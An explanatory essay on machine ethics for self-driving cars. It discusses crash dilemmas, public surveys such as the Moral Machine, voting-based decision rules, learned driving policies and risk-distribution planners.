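The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus accepted that there are genuine dilemmas, but denied that they show a flaw in people's principles. In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), she compared moral principles to the rules of a card game in which black cards beat red cards and high cards beat low ones. The players are stuck if one turns up a red ace and the other a black two. But the rules are consistent, because the cards could fall so that no conflict arises. Marcus concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer dilemmas come up. For a car, that might mean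 slowing down on a narrow bridge.

The options may instead be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test. If going off the bridge and hitting the bus were equally good, a tiny improvement to one would make it the better choice. Suppose the occupant's risk in the drop fell from 90 to 89 percent. An engineer who was torn before would probably still be torn, which suggests that the two were never equal. But an engineer who didn't know which was better would react the same way, so the test can't show whether the right answer is unknown or doesn't exist.

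In practice, incommensurability is less of a problem for a car's decision strategy than it may appear. If neither path is better, both may be permissible, and a strategy that picks either one is not mistaken. The argument from human difficulty rests on the mistaken assumption that without a single right answer, no answer is acceptable. A morally correct strategy would be impossible only in a dilemma where every path is wrong. Even then, the car's makers would have to choose a strategy, and they could still rule out squeezing past the bus.

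### Who gets to choose?

If several strategies are permissible, somebody has to choose one. In 2014, the Canadian philosopher Jason Millar used the tunnel problem to ask who that should be. A self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its only passenger. Millar thinks there is no right answer, and that engineers shouldn't make this choice for a passenger, just as doctors shouldn't decide on a patient's medical treatment at the end of life. He thinks the buyer should be able to choose the car's ethical settings, within limits. For example, he would not allow a setting that swerved only to avoid males.

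Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2017) proposed a device for this, the "ethical knob". At one end the car gives priority to other people, at the other end to its passengers, and in the middle it weighs all lives equally. The bridge case shows how sensitive such a knob could be. Let w be the weight of the occupant's life when everyone else's counts as 1. The drop then scores 0.9w and the head-on crash scores 0.3w + 0.8. The car chooses the lower score, so it hits the bus if w is greater than 4/3. A passenger who values their own life at one and a half strangers' lives would therefore make the car hit a bus with 40 people on board.

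In a reply to Millar on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, the philosopher Roger Crisp suggests that the tunnel problem may have a right answer which nobody knows. He thinks buyers might still be allowed to choose, because nobody can show that their choice is wrong. But he also sees an argument for swerving. Many people think it would be wrong to hit the child, and few think it would be wrong for a driver to die saving the child. A driver who wants to minimise the chance of acting wrongly should therefore swerve, and other things being equal, so should a self-driving car.

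This argument works better for drivers than for cars. A reader of the blog objected that passengers don't sacrifice themselves when the car chooses to kill them, and that the passenger could also be a child. Many people who admire a driver for swerving would object to a manufacturer making that choice for a passenger. Once there is a serious chance that swerving is wrong too, it is no longer the safe option, and the engineer must again weigh one possible wrong against another.

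Millar's medical comparison has a similar weakness. Patients choose treatment for themselves, but the owner of a car would be choosing for the child as well. Another reader proposed a closer comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. This comparison seems decisive against leaving the whole choice to the owner. It doesn't rule out every personal setting, because passengers could reasonably ask for a car that puts them at more risk to protect others. When the Open Roboethics initiative polled readers about the tunnel problem, 44 percent wanted the passenger to decide, 33 percent wanted lawmakers to decide, and 12 percent wanted the designer or manufacturer to decide.

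Gogoll and Müller's case for a single compulsory setting applies to the knob. Owners who are allowed to adjust it will be tempted to favour their own safety, and a law that fixed the setting would remove that temptation. The argument holds even if no setting is morally correct, because it depends only on what owners want. But people who never travel by car have no reason to accept a setting just because it suits owners.

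Arfini and colleagues propose that national regulations set the outer limits, manufacturers choose policies within them, and buyers choose among the remaining options. Arfini and colleagues worry that people would refuse to buy cars that might sacrifice them without their agreement, and expect towns to keep out cars that protect their passengers no matter who else is harmed. Dividing the decision this way could address both concerns about public acceptance. But regulators would still have to decide how much choice to give buyers, which in the bridge case means deciding whether w may exceed 4/3.

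Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair think the public has to settle such questions. In *Enter Technico*, a review of their book on self-driving cars, Hölzer (2025) quotes their conclusion that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill." A public decision would at least give the child's parents a say alongside the car's owner.

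## Can a strategy be built from the judgments of many people?

A public decision about crash dilemmas must start with some knowledge of what the public thinks. According to the argument from human difficulty, pooled opinion cannot supply a sound strategy, because people disagree and a majority can be wrong. Researchers have nevertheless put crash dilemmas to millions of people, and one group has turned the answers into a rule a car could follow.

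### What people approve of and what they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported six online surveys of Americans, with 1,928 participants in total. In the first survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23 percent approved, and the share rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

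Participants in the third survey imagined themselves in the car with someone else, such as a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as moral. The researchers then asked them how likely they were to buy each of two cars, on a scale up to 100. The median answer was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and 50 for a car that would protect them, even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians.

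In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave killing the passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for how moral it was, 50 as a setting for other people's cars, and 33 as a setting for a car they might buy themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people think everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each is tempted to ride in one that doesn't.

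Gogoll and Müller argued that self-interested buyers in this position should want a single compulsory setting, but the people in these surveys did not. Even in the most favourable scenario, support for government regulation averaged about 42 out of 100. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that a law requiring cars to minimise casualties could increase deaths by putting people off a safer technology. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, autonomous cars would kill 100, and the law would save two of those 100. If the law delayed the switch to autonomous cars by a year, 900 more people would die, and the law would take 450 years to save that many.

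People gave these answers in 2015, when nobody could buy such a car, and Bonnefon and colleagues say the gap may not last. Passengers in a robotaxi don't buy the car, and they may never ask how it would treat them in a crash. But the surveys show that people can morally approve of a strategy without accepting it. A manufacturer would get different answers if it asked people what is right and what they would buy.

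### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is a website called the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma shows a self-driving car with failed brakes that will kill one group of up to five characters if it stays on course and another group if it swerves. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The 20 types of character include a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

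The researchers wanted to know how much each of nine factors influences people:

- whether the characters are humans or pets
- how many there are
- their age
- their sex
- their physical fitness
- their social status
- whether they are passengers or pedestrians
- whether pedestrians are crossing legally
- whether the car has to swerve to spare them

A single answer reveals little about this. If a visitor spares three children crossing on a green light and kills one old man crossing on a red light, the reason could be number, age or the law. The researchers separated the factors with conjoint analysis, a method that relies on varying them at random. In the dilemmas about age, for example, both groups had the same number of people and the same mix of sexes, but one group was younger. The experiment randomly assigned which group was crossing illegally, which was in the car, and which would die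 if the car stayed on course. Over millions of dilemmas, these factors favoured the younger group about as often as the older one, so their effects cancelled out.

The analysis then subtracts the probability that visitors spared the older group from the probability that they spared the younger one, which gives 0.49. Since one group or the other always survives, visitors must have spared the younger group about 75 percent of the time and the older group about 25 percent. The figure would be the same whether three quarters of people always favoured the young or everybody did so three times out of four.

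Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. When characters appeared alone, visitors spared the criminal less often than the dog.

#### How much people disagree

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants. They used a program to group countries with similar sets of nine preferences, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries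 also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and a stronger one for women and for the physically fit.

These differences are mostly of degree. Nearly half a million visitors filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and Awad and colleagues divided them by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these groups reversed any of the nine preferences. For instance, male and female visitors both spared women more often than men, though the margin was smaller among male visitors. This weakens the objection that people disagree too much for their opinions to be pooled, at least for the factors the website included.

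The visitors were not a representative sample, since they found the website and chose to take part. Most of those who answered the questionnaire were men, had been to college, and were in their 20s or 30s. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population by age, sex, income and education, only the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians changed direction or rank. That is reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. People who choose to play an online game about fatal crashes may think about such crashes differently from people who don't.

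### From answers to a decision rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine's data to build a system that chooses for a car. They intended it only for dilemmas that remain after the car has run out of technical ways to avoid harm and the law has failed to settle the matter. It works in four steps:

1. **Collect answers.** They started from 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
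2. **Learn a model of each voter.** The program describes an outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or dogs it involves and whether they are crossing legally. It gives each voter a weight for each number. An outcome's score is the sum of its numbers multiplied by the voter's weights, and the program picks the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.
3. **Average the models.** A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the program averages all the weights beforehand into a single set.
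4. **Vote on new cases.** The car scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

The last step selects the highest-scoring outcome in the averaged model without holding an election. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that an election is unnecessary if voters behave as the model assumes. Any voting rule applied to the averaged model would count that outcome among its winners, as long as the rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalizes an option because a voter moved it up. Engineers would therefore not have to choose between, for example, the Borda rule and a simple count of first choices.

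Under the Borda rule, the car's choice on the bridge could depend on whether anyone had listed the option of squeezing past the bus. The system also avoids this problem because it gives each outcome a single score, so removing one outcome cannot change the order of the others.

A drawback of the averaging is that one strong preference can outweigh two milder ones. In the model, the larger the difference between two outcomes' scores, the more likely a voter is to prefer the higher-scoring one. The chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal and 84 percent when they differ by 1. Suppose three voters are choosing between sending the car off the bridge and hitting the bus.

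| Voter | Score of the drop minus score of hitting the bus | Chance of voting for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 84% |
| Second | 1 | 84% |
| Third | −3 | 0.1% |
| Average | −0.33 | 56% |

The average difference is negative, so the car hits the bus, even though the drop would get 56 percent of the votes on average. Conflicts like this seem to be rare. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a simulated vote among the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two agreed 98.2 percent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 percent when there were ten.

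#### What the accuracy figures leave out

Those percentages compare two calculations based on the same models of voters, so they don't show whether the models predict what the actual voters would choose. Noothigattu and colleagues say they had no way to check this. In a test with invented voters whose preferences they knew, the models picked the right winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4 percent with 100. The Moral Machine supplied only about 14 choices per voter, from which the program had to estimate 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues cite later work suggesting that treating voters as somewhat alike can improve the results.

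A more serious gap is that the Moral Machine leaves out risk. In its scenarios, everyone in one group dies and everyone in the other survives, but on the bridge the car has to compare chances of death. None of the 23 numbers represents a probability, and none of the 1.3 million voters answered a question about one. An engineer could multiply each death by its probability and give the system the expected total. But harm minimisation treats risk this way and a supporter of maximin would object, so the engineer would be settling the main dispute about the bridge without asking the voters.

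Noothigattu and colleagues concede that some visitors may have been poorly informed or careless, but expect much of this noise to cancel out when the program combines everyone's answers. The 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be right. If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time, but if each has a 45 percent chance, it is wrong just as often. Combining many answers therefore cancels out random mistakes but reinforces those that people share. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease problem, a change of wording pushed philosophers' choices in one direction, and asking more philosophers would not have cancelled that out.

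Voters could also try to manipulate the result. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the theory behind the system, leaves open whether people could gain by lying about their preferences or by voting several times. Visitors to the Moral Machine could play as often as they liked. Repeat play hardly matters in a game, but if the answers controlled real cars, a cycling club or a carmaker would have a reason to organise its supporters.

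Some of these problems shrink when the voters are the people affected. Some members of the group used the same approach to help a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work and, according to the researchers, answered thoughtfully. People affected by a decision could also see that others like them had helped make it. A similar panel for cars might include cyclists, bus passengers and parents of young children, though nobody knows beforehand who will be in a particular crash.

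### Do the answers show what people think?

A visitor to the Moral Machine who thinks a person's sex shouldn't matter still has to choose whether the man or the woman dies. If 55 percent of such visitors spare the woman, only because they have to click on something, the analysis will show a preference of 0.10 for women.

In *Life and death decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that the format explains much of the apparent support for treating people differently by sex, age, fitness or status. When they added a third option, to treat both groups equally, many people chose it. The Moral Machine's researchers replied that this wording was loaded, because few people like to reject something called "equal treatment". They pointed out that in one of Bigman and Gray's studies, a less flattering wording reduced the share of people choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

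Each side has found a real fault in the other's method, since forcing people to choose hides indifference and giving the indifferent option an attractive label exaggerates it. An engineer asking whether the public would let a car consider someone's age can therefore get very different answers depending on how the question is asked. In a later paper with Bigman, Paulo adds that "equal" treatment can mean several things. Tossing a coin between one person and five could count as equal treatment, but so could always sparing the five. He and Bigman propose asking about impartiality instead.

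#### Would people give the same answer twice?

LaCroix cites the philosopher Hubert Etienne's objection that individual opinions about such dilemmas may be highly volatile over time. The Moral Machine can't test this directly because it draws its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice. People may also change their answers without changing their minds. For example, those who switched in Bostyn's shock experiments may have wanted all along to spread the pain evenly.

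The averages in the Moral Machine look steadier. The nine preferences Awad and colleagues measured were much the same from the first dilemma in a session to the thirteenth. Averages can be steady even if individuals waver. Suppose people have fixed preferences but click on the wrong outcome 15 percent of the time. Each mistake moves a vote from one side to the other, so a true gap of 0.70 between the sides would appear as 0.70 × (1 − 2 × 0.15), or 0.49. Random errors like these make a preference look weaker than it is but don't reverse it.

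People who sometimes contradict themselves therefore do little harm to a decision rule based on averages. A shift in overall opinion would be a bigger problem, for example if a car killed a child and the video spread. Manufacturers would have to decide whether to update their cars to match, and a rule that changed with the news would be hard to justify to the people it put at risk.

### Can the majority be wrong?

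In a letter to *Nature*, Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) argued that the Moral Machine experiment "is no basis for policymaking". John Harris, who devised the survival lottery, was harsher in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), accusing the researchers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what cars can do and about the nature of morality and law. *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster* calls the results "morally monstrous".

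Awad and colleagues claimed less than some of this criticism suggests. They wrote that policymakers should not treat their data as the final word, and that public preference need not be the main basis for policy. They argued for asking the public because, even if ethicists agreed on how cars should act, the ethicists' work would be useless if citizens rejected the answer and refused to use the cars. As an example of how the data could help, they noted that Germany's official guidelines forbid cars to weigh people's age, and that a government following them should expect a backlash when a car spares an adult instead of a child.

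Noothigattu and colleagues go further, because their system turns the preferences into actions. They reason that, since ethicists have not agreed on true principles, the best available substitute is an approximation on which society agrees. LaCroix objects that this uses survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of questions with a way of scoring a program's answers. A benchmark of photographs works because whether a picture shows a cat is a matter of fact. But if researchers score a car by how closely its choices match those of Moral Machine visitors, they measure how well it predicts opinion, though they may describe the result as a measure of ethics. LaCroix adds that philosophers never designed trolley cases as benchmarks. Foot, for example, wanted to explain people's verdicts.

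Facts about what people prefer can't establish what is right without a further premise, such as that what most people prefer is right. The Moral Machine's results give reasons to doubt that premise. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may make people think the rich matter more, but nobody would accept that as a justification for a car that hits the poor to spare the rich. This objection would apply even if the sample were perfectly representative and people's answers were firm.

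Even a well-founded preference may be misread. Noothigattu and colleagues, discussing a similar project on kidney donation, point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. Similarly, the gap of 0.49 doesn't mean that a young person's life is worth the lives of three old people. Yet a car that must hit either one child or three pensioners has to make this kind of comparison.

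Agreement among millions of people is still some evidence of what is right, especially when it matches the judgments people keep after reflection. The preferences for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer both match those judgments. They are also the least controversial parts of any strategy, so the survey mostly confirms what engineers could already assume. It is more useful for predicting which rules the public will accept and which ones a government will have to explain.

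### Can a machine learn better judgment than its teachers have?

The systems so far reproduce people's opinions. Goodall hoped in 2014 that a machine might do better by learning from people under better conditions than drivers ever have. His proposal has three phases:

1. Engineers give the car rules based on widely shared principles, such as that injury is preferable to death, and have it minimise overall damage.
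2. The car learns from simulations and from recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. People score its possible actions as more or less ethical, with no time pressure. The rules from the first phase remain in force as limits.
3. The car explains its decisions in ordinary language, so that people can find and correct its mistakes.

Goodall took the idea from automatic translation, where programs that learned from examples had overtaken programs that followed experts' rules. He saw two dangers. The car might copy what people do instead of what they believe is right. For example, a driver might push another vehicle into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision, even though that is unethical. A manufacturer might also hide a bias towards its own customers inside a neural network, where outsiders could detect it only from long-term crash statistics.

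A program trained on people's scores can outdo them by averaging out their random slips, applying their standards when they would panic, and predicting injuries more accurately. But if most of those people share a moral mistake, the program that fits their scores best will repeat it. Goodall's fixed rules would block only mistakes that the people who wrote the rules had already recognised.

#### Predicting people's answers

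The software Goodall was waiting for now exists, and researchers have begun to test it on moral questions. In *SimBench* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues tested how well 45 language models could predict groups of people's answers to 20 sets of questions, including the Moral Machine's. A model estimates what share of people chose each answer. It scores 100 for exactly the right shares and 0 if it does no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. Suppose 75 percent of people spare the younger group. An even split would be off by 25 points. A model that estimates 65 percent is off by 10 points, which is 60 percent less error, so it scores about 60.

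The best model averaged 40.8 over all the collections. Larger models generally scored higher, so newer ones may well do better. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions when people largely agreed, but worsened them when people were divided, as they are in many crash dilemmas. An accurate model could spare engineers a new survey for every kind of crash. But a perfect score on the question about age would show only that the model had correctly predicted that a quarter of people would spare the older group, not whether those people were right to do so.

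#### Learning from feedback

*The Ethical Decision Head* comes close to Goodall's second phase. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios in which braking cannot prevent a crash and the car must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. For each scenario, a rulebook identified the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. Separately, two people from a college population who had not studied ethical theory compared pairs of actions and judged which was more ethical. A program called a reward model learned from these comparisons to score each action. The model used the same logistic formula that Sütfeld and colleagues applied to drivers' choices in virtual reality.

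The car's software was then trained to choose actions. The learned score made up 70 percent of its reward, and fixed safety requirements made up the rest.

The software agreed with the rulebook in 42.5 percent of the 40 scenarios that the designers had held back for testing. When they removed the human feedback and trained the software directly on the outcomes, agreement reached 90.3 percent. *The Ethical Decision Head* concludes that the two raters favored self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the software accurately learned this preference.

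A simpler explanation is that two people's opinions may have been too little for the reward model to learn from, which *The Ethical Decision Head* lists among its limitations. The software trained on feedback never swerved left, although the rulebook required this in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A car that always swerved left would have agreed with the rulebook half the time without learning anything.

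Both percentages measure how often the software agreed with a rulebook, not whether it chose correctly. The rulebook was written on the assumption that hitting the fewest pedestrians is right. It did not count deaths inside the car, so it would be a poor standard for the bridge, where the occupant faces the greatest danger.

#### Giving a language model ethical texts

A strategy could also be based on a moral tradition instead of the opinions of ordinary people. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then condensed the keywords into ten principles, including benevolence, propriety and moderation. They prepared 135 traffic situations, each with the relevant principles, a line of reasoning and an action. One of the researchers, who has a doctorate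 in Chinese philosophy, checked them all. At every step of a simulated drive, the system finds the three situations most similar to the current one and gives them to a language model, which chooses whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on.

The researchers counted how often the car completed 30 steps on a motorway without a collision, in 200 runs for each level of traffic.

| What the language model received | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
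|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situations with Confucian principles | 93% | 86% | 72% |
| The same situations without the principles | 85.5% | 77% | 67% |
| Similar situations with general safety rules | 88% | 72% | 44% |
| Similar situations with instructions to drive cautiously | 93% | 76% | 55% |

The principles seem to have helped, though the 5-point difference between the first two rows in dense traffic could be due to chance. They also made the car somewhat slower relative to surrounding traffic. Bi and colleagues think the principles encourage restraint and consideration for other drivers, which would explain both results. A car that still crashes in more than a quarter of short runs is far from ready for the road, but the comparison suggests that moral language can influence how a car drives.

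The experiment measured collisions and included no crash dilemmas. Bi and colleagues also had a third party assess whether the system's reasoning and decisions conformed to Confucian values, which measures agreement with a tradition rather than with a crowd. Collisions are a better test in one respect, because a simulator can register them regardless of anyone's moral views. With this kind of feedback, a machine can become a safer driver than the people it learned from. A simulator could also count the deaths on the bridge, but it could not determine whether the car should have put its occupant or the bus passengers at greater risk.

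## Does safe driving require answers to crash dilemmas?

The argument from human difficulty starts from the premise that an autonomous vehicle needs a decision strategy for crash dilemmas. Some philosophers and engineers think this premise draws attention away from more important decisions in ordinary traffic, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. They say that crash dilemmas are rare and differ from trolley cases in important ways, and that a car that meets one can usually brake.

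### How traffic differs from a trolley case

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can avoid the truck only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. As described, the case resembles Switch, but in a real crash the outcomes would be uncertain. The car lacks information about the truck's load, how slippery the road is, and whether the truck driver will brake half a second before impact. The pedestrian might also step out of the way. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people who would refuse to kill the pedestrian for certain might accept a 1 percent chance of killing him to save the five. Trolley cases don't raise the question of how much risk is acceptable, because their outcomes are certain.

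The passer-by in a trolley case decides alone and at once, knowing only a few facts, whereas engineers, lawyers, officials and the public share the decision about a car's programming and can consider whatever they think relevant. They also have to settle who is responsible if something goes wrong, which trolley cases leave out. Nyholm and Smids cite the philosopher Allen Wood, who points out that a real tram company would keep passers-by away from the switch.

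A rule for emergencies can also affect how many emergencies there are, because road users can change their behaviour in response to a car's software. Geisslinger and colleagues mention the worry that pedestrians will step out in front of self-driving cars once they know the cars always stop.

Roff (2018) adds in *The folly of trolleys* that a car makes a long series of small choices instead of one big one. Engineers can model this as a "partially observable Markov decision process". The car cannot observe everything around it, so it works with probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that a pedestrian is about to cross. It picks the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards, counting later rewards for less. Then it updates the probabilities from its sensors and chooses again. Such a car might slow down beside a parked van, losing a little time so that it can stop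 if a child appears.

Like LaCroix, Roff doubts that engineers could train a car on trolley cases, because people disagree about the right answers. Roff thinks the moral choice is which objectives engineers give the car and how they trade them off. That seems right, but the dilemma remains, because the same objectives determine what the car does on Goodall's bridge.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who worked with engineers at Stanford, wrote in The Conversation in 2018 that he was surprised their meetings were about how a car should approach a crosswalk. Any car moving faster than walking pace may be unable to stop for a child who runs out at the last second, so choosing its speed involves the same trade-off as setting a speed limit. Engineers can't avoid the choice by copying human drivers, because drivers' habits are sometimes unfair. Himmelreich cites research in Portland, Oregon,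 which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white pedestrians before one stopped, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer to cross.

### Do rare cases need a rule?

Geoff Keeling, the critic of Leben's algorithm, argued in a 2020 paper that trolley cases can be useful without resembling real crashes. By removing all but one or two factors from a case, a philosopher can test whether those factors matter morally. A factor that matters when the outcome is certain, such as the number of people in danger, probably still matters when the outcome is uncertain, though other considerations then apply too. This is a good reply to the list of differences between trolley cases and real crashes, but it helps engineers only if philosophers can agree on what the cases show.

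Some object that crash dilemmas are rare, but Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, reply that even rare dilemmas need a rule. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, notes that Americans drive 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, so unusual situations should arise steadily. Even cars that never made a mistake would share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In 2000, the United States had 256,000 crashes involving wildlife.

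The rarer crash dilemmas are, the less the choice of rule matters. Suppose a country's self-driving cars meet ten dilemmas a year in which harm minimisation and maximin disagree, with an average difference of 0.2 expected deaths. The choice between the rules then makes a difference of two expected deaths a year. A slight change in how the same cars pass cyclists every day could easily make a larger difference.

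### Is it enough to brake?

Braking and steering both use the grip of a car's tyres, which is limited. Suppose the tyres can change the car's speed or direction by at most 8 metres per second every second, as on a dry road. If *b* is the part used for braking and *s* the part used for steering, then

b² + s² ≤ 8²

A car that uses 4.8 for steering has 6.4 left for braking, and one that steers as hard as possible cannot brake at all. If the software commands more combined steering and braking than the tires' total grip allows, the car skids.

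Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that, given these limits and how little information the car will have in an emergency, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. This conflicts with Goodall's point that braking and swerving together is often better than braking alone at highway speed.

Braking distance grows with the square of a car's speed, but the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to speed. This is because moving 2 metres sideways with the tyres at full grip takes about a second at any speed, half of it to start the sideways movement and half to stop it.

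| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 2 metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 8 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 14 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 28 m |

On these figures, a car travelling faster than about 58 km/h needs less distance to swerve than to stop. In practice the threshold is higher, because a car needs time to turn its wheels and few cars can steer at the limit of their grip without losing control.

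Swerving is also worse if it fails. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h detects an obstacle 30 metres ahead. If it brakes, it hits the obstacle at about 61 km/h. If it swerves, it just misses the obstacle but hits anyone in the next lane at nearly 100 km/h, with more than two and a half times the energy. The best choice depends on what the car knows about the next lane. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, imagines a car that is 98 percent certain its blind spot is clear. Swerving then looks better, so Davnall's "always" seems too strong for a car with good sensors all round.

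However, a car with a clear lane beside it does not face a crash dilemma. In a dilemma, swerving would also endanger someone, usually at a higher speed than braking would. The case for braking is therefore stronger in dilemmas than in other emergencies. Hölzer argues that braking should be the default in crash scenarios, rather than evasive action. Thomson eventually concluded that it is not permissible to redirect a vehicle towards someone. Hölzer suggests that if philosophers cannot explain why it would be permissible, engineers could stop treating redirection as an option.

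Braking helps less when the danger is coming towards the car. In Goodall's bridge example, the car would still hit the bus, though more slowly, and in Nyholm and Smids's example, the truck would still hit the five passengers. Goodall also warns that stopping completely is often unsafe on fast roads. And if five people are straight ahead and one is to the side, a car that brakes instead of swerving may still kill the five.

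A rule that a car should brake and stay in its lane is therefore a way of handling crash dilemmas, and it has moral consequences. It leaves people already in the car's path in danger and protects people beside the road, who often have no part in the situation. Engineers can reasonably make it the default without solving the trolley problem, but they still have to justify it to the people in the car's path.

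### Small risks repeated many times

Goodall points out that drivers make an ethical decision when they cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room, because they shift risk from one person to another. Suppose a self-driving car with one occupant is about to pass a cyclist while traffic is coming the other way. The car can pass close to the cyclist (Position 1) or move towards the oncoming traffic (Position 2). The figures below are illustrative and leave out the people in the oncoming vehicles.

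| | Cyclist's risk of death, per million passes | Occupant's risk of death, per million passes | Total deaths in a billion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2,100 |
| Position 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2,300 |

Harm minimisation selects Position 1 because fewer people die, while maximin selects Position 2 because the highest individual risk is 1.2 instead of 1.8. Over a billion passes, Position 2 saves 700 cyclists but results in 900 more occupant deaths. The two principles disagree in the same way as on the bridge, even though almost every pass ends with nobody hurt.

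The car could also wait behind the cyclist. Goodall cites the US Department of Transportation's 2015 recommended values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of a traveller's time. At those values, the risk in Position 1 costs about $20 per pass, worth an hour and a half of the occupant's time, so the car should clearly wait. If the risks were a thousand times smaller, which is probably closer to reality, the cost would be about 2 cents, or five seconds of waiting. The car would then often have good reason to pass, and the two rules would still put it in different positions.

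Engineers already make choices that shift risk from some road users to others. Goodall describes a patent in which a self-driving car is in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The self-driving car moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, though neither group was consulted.

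Another patent, from Google, gives a penalty of 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 to being hit by an oncoming vehicle, and 10 to losing a camera's view. The software multiplies each penalty by the probability of the event and adds up the results. Goodall notes that these numbers are only examples, but any such list implies how much worse one harm is than another. In this one, hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as being hit by an oncoming vehicle.

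### A planner that distributes risk

The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues makes these trade-offs openly. It estimates harm with a formula fitted to American crash records. The formula starts with how sharply a collision would change each party's velocity. For road users A and B, with masses *m*, speeds *v* and an angle α between their directions, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

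Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The difference in speed is 30 km/h. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 28 km/h, and the car's by less than 2 km/h. A logistic curve then converts the change in velocity and the area of impact into a harm score between 0 and 1, which represents the probability of at least a serious injury. The designers chose not to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, so the planner does not use even the widely accepted judgment that killing is worse than injuring.

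After multiplying each person's harm score by the probability of a collision, the planner combines the resulting risks according to four principles:

- **Bayes principle:** the average risk to everyone nearby should be low.
- **Equality principle:** the differences between people's risks should be small.
- **Maximin principle:** the greatest harm anyone could suffer should be small, however unlikely it is.
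- **Responsibility principle:** the risk to people who are responsible for the danger should count for less.

The total cost of a path's risks is

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

Each *J* is the score for one principle, and each *w* is a weight that the designer chooses. Unlike Leben's maximin principle, which compares people's chances of survival, the one here ignores probability.

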